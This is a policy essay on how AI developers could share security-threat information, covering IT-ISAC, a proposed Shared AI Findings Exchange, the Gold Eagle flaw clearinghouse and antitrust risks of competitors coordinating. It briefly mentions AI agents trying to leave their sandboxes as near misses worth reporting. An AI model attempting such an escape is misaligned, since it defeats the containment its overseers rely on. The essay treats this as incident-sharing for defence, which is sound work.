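IT-ISAC, the existing centre for the information technology sector, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should use the centres already in place. It has an obvious interest in that outcome, but Mitch and colleagues, who don't, also suggest that AI developers could form a special group inside IT-ISAC. They would create a dedicated centre only if developers clearly showed that they wanted one.

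Their caution comes from the record of earlier efforts. They found many federal sharing platforms that industry didn't use much or that didn't improve the quality of threat information, and they cite a 2020 inspector general's report. Their interviewees complained that government information was sometimes irrelevant and that too many agencies wanted to be the point of contact. In a 2019 survey of organisations that used threat intelligence, only 17% of respondents named sharing centres as their main source.

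This evidence should lower expectations but not rule the idea out. A company can get most of its warnings from a commercial supplier and still benefit from an occasional warning that only a competitor could give. The survey is also old, and most of the criticism concerns government-built platforms. A hub with six members and its own assessment findings would at least have information that nobody could buy elsewhere.

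The newest proposal is a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for confidential reports of security incidents and near misses. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed it in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Nvidia had announced the alliance in July, days after the Hugging Face break-in. Under the draft, SAFE would warn affected organisations promptly and could publish reusable tests and detection rules, and no single company could control its findings.

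Jacob Krell, who had criticised the size of METR's team at Anthropic, thinks near misses would be the most valuable part. When an AI agent tries to leave its sandbox and fails, nobody outside the company hears about it, but another developer running a similar agent would want to know what the agent tried.

SAFE's main weakness is its membership. The alliance lists more than 100 companies, including Microsoft and Hugging Face, but Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Asked whether rivals would share, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford conceded that some companies would always wonder if sharing was in their interest. SAFE could disguise the source of a lesson far better than a group of six could, but it would lack findings from several of the companies whose weights states would most like to steal. A lesson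 sent to all its members would also be nearly public.

The US government now has a clearinghouse for flaws in software products, called Gold Eagle. It checks reports of flaws that AI models have discovered, removes duplicates and helps get repairs to users, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. If assessors found a flaw in a storage product that several developers use, Gold Eagle might be a good place to report it, because the manufacturer could fix it for everyone. It would be much less help with a forgotten copy of the weights, because that problem comes from the developer's own practices and not from a product that a manufacturer could fix.

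### What competitors may tell one another

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, and regular meetings between the security chiefs of six rival developers could lead to one. Advice to set an alarm on bulk reads of model weights is unlikely to hurt customers, but the chiefs could reveal business plans while discussing security. For example, a chief who says a repair must wait until a training run ends in June tells five competitors roughly when to expect a new model.

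Some agreements could be unlawful even if made for good reasons. If all six developers agreed to hold back new models until each had fixed a containment flaw, a court might treat that as an agreement to limit what customers can buy. If they agreed to stop using a storage company with poor security, the company could complain of a boycott. Each developer can safely make either decision alone after reading the same warning, so the hub should send technical advice and let each member decide how to respond.

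The antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives some protection while it lasts, but the act expressly does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges about future competitive plans. The day after a presidential task force met in November, EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the task force had discussed standards for how AI developers share cybersecurity information. It had not adopted any rule or new legal protection.

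A hub reduces the risk if developers send their findings to it instead of to each other, and if a lawyer attends any meeting they hold. If developers came to need the warnings to protect their models, a newcomer that the six refused to admit might also have a complaint. That complaint would be harder to bring if the hub published admission rules that any developer able to keep the warnings secret could meet.
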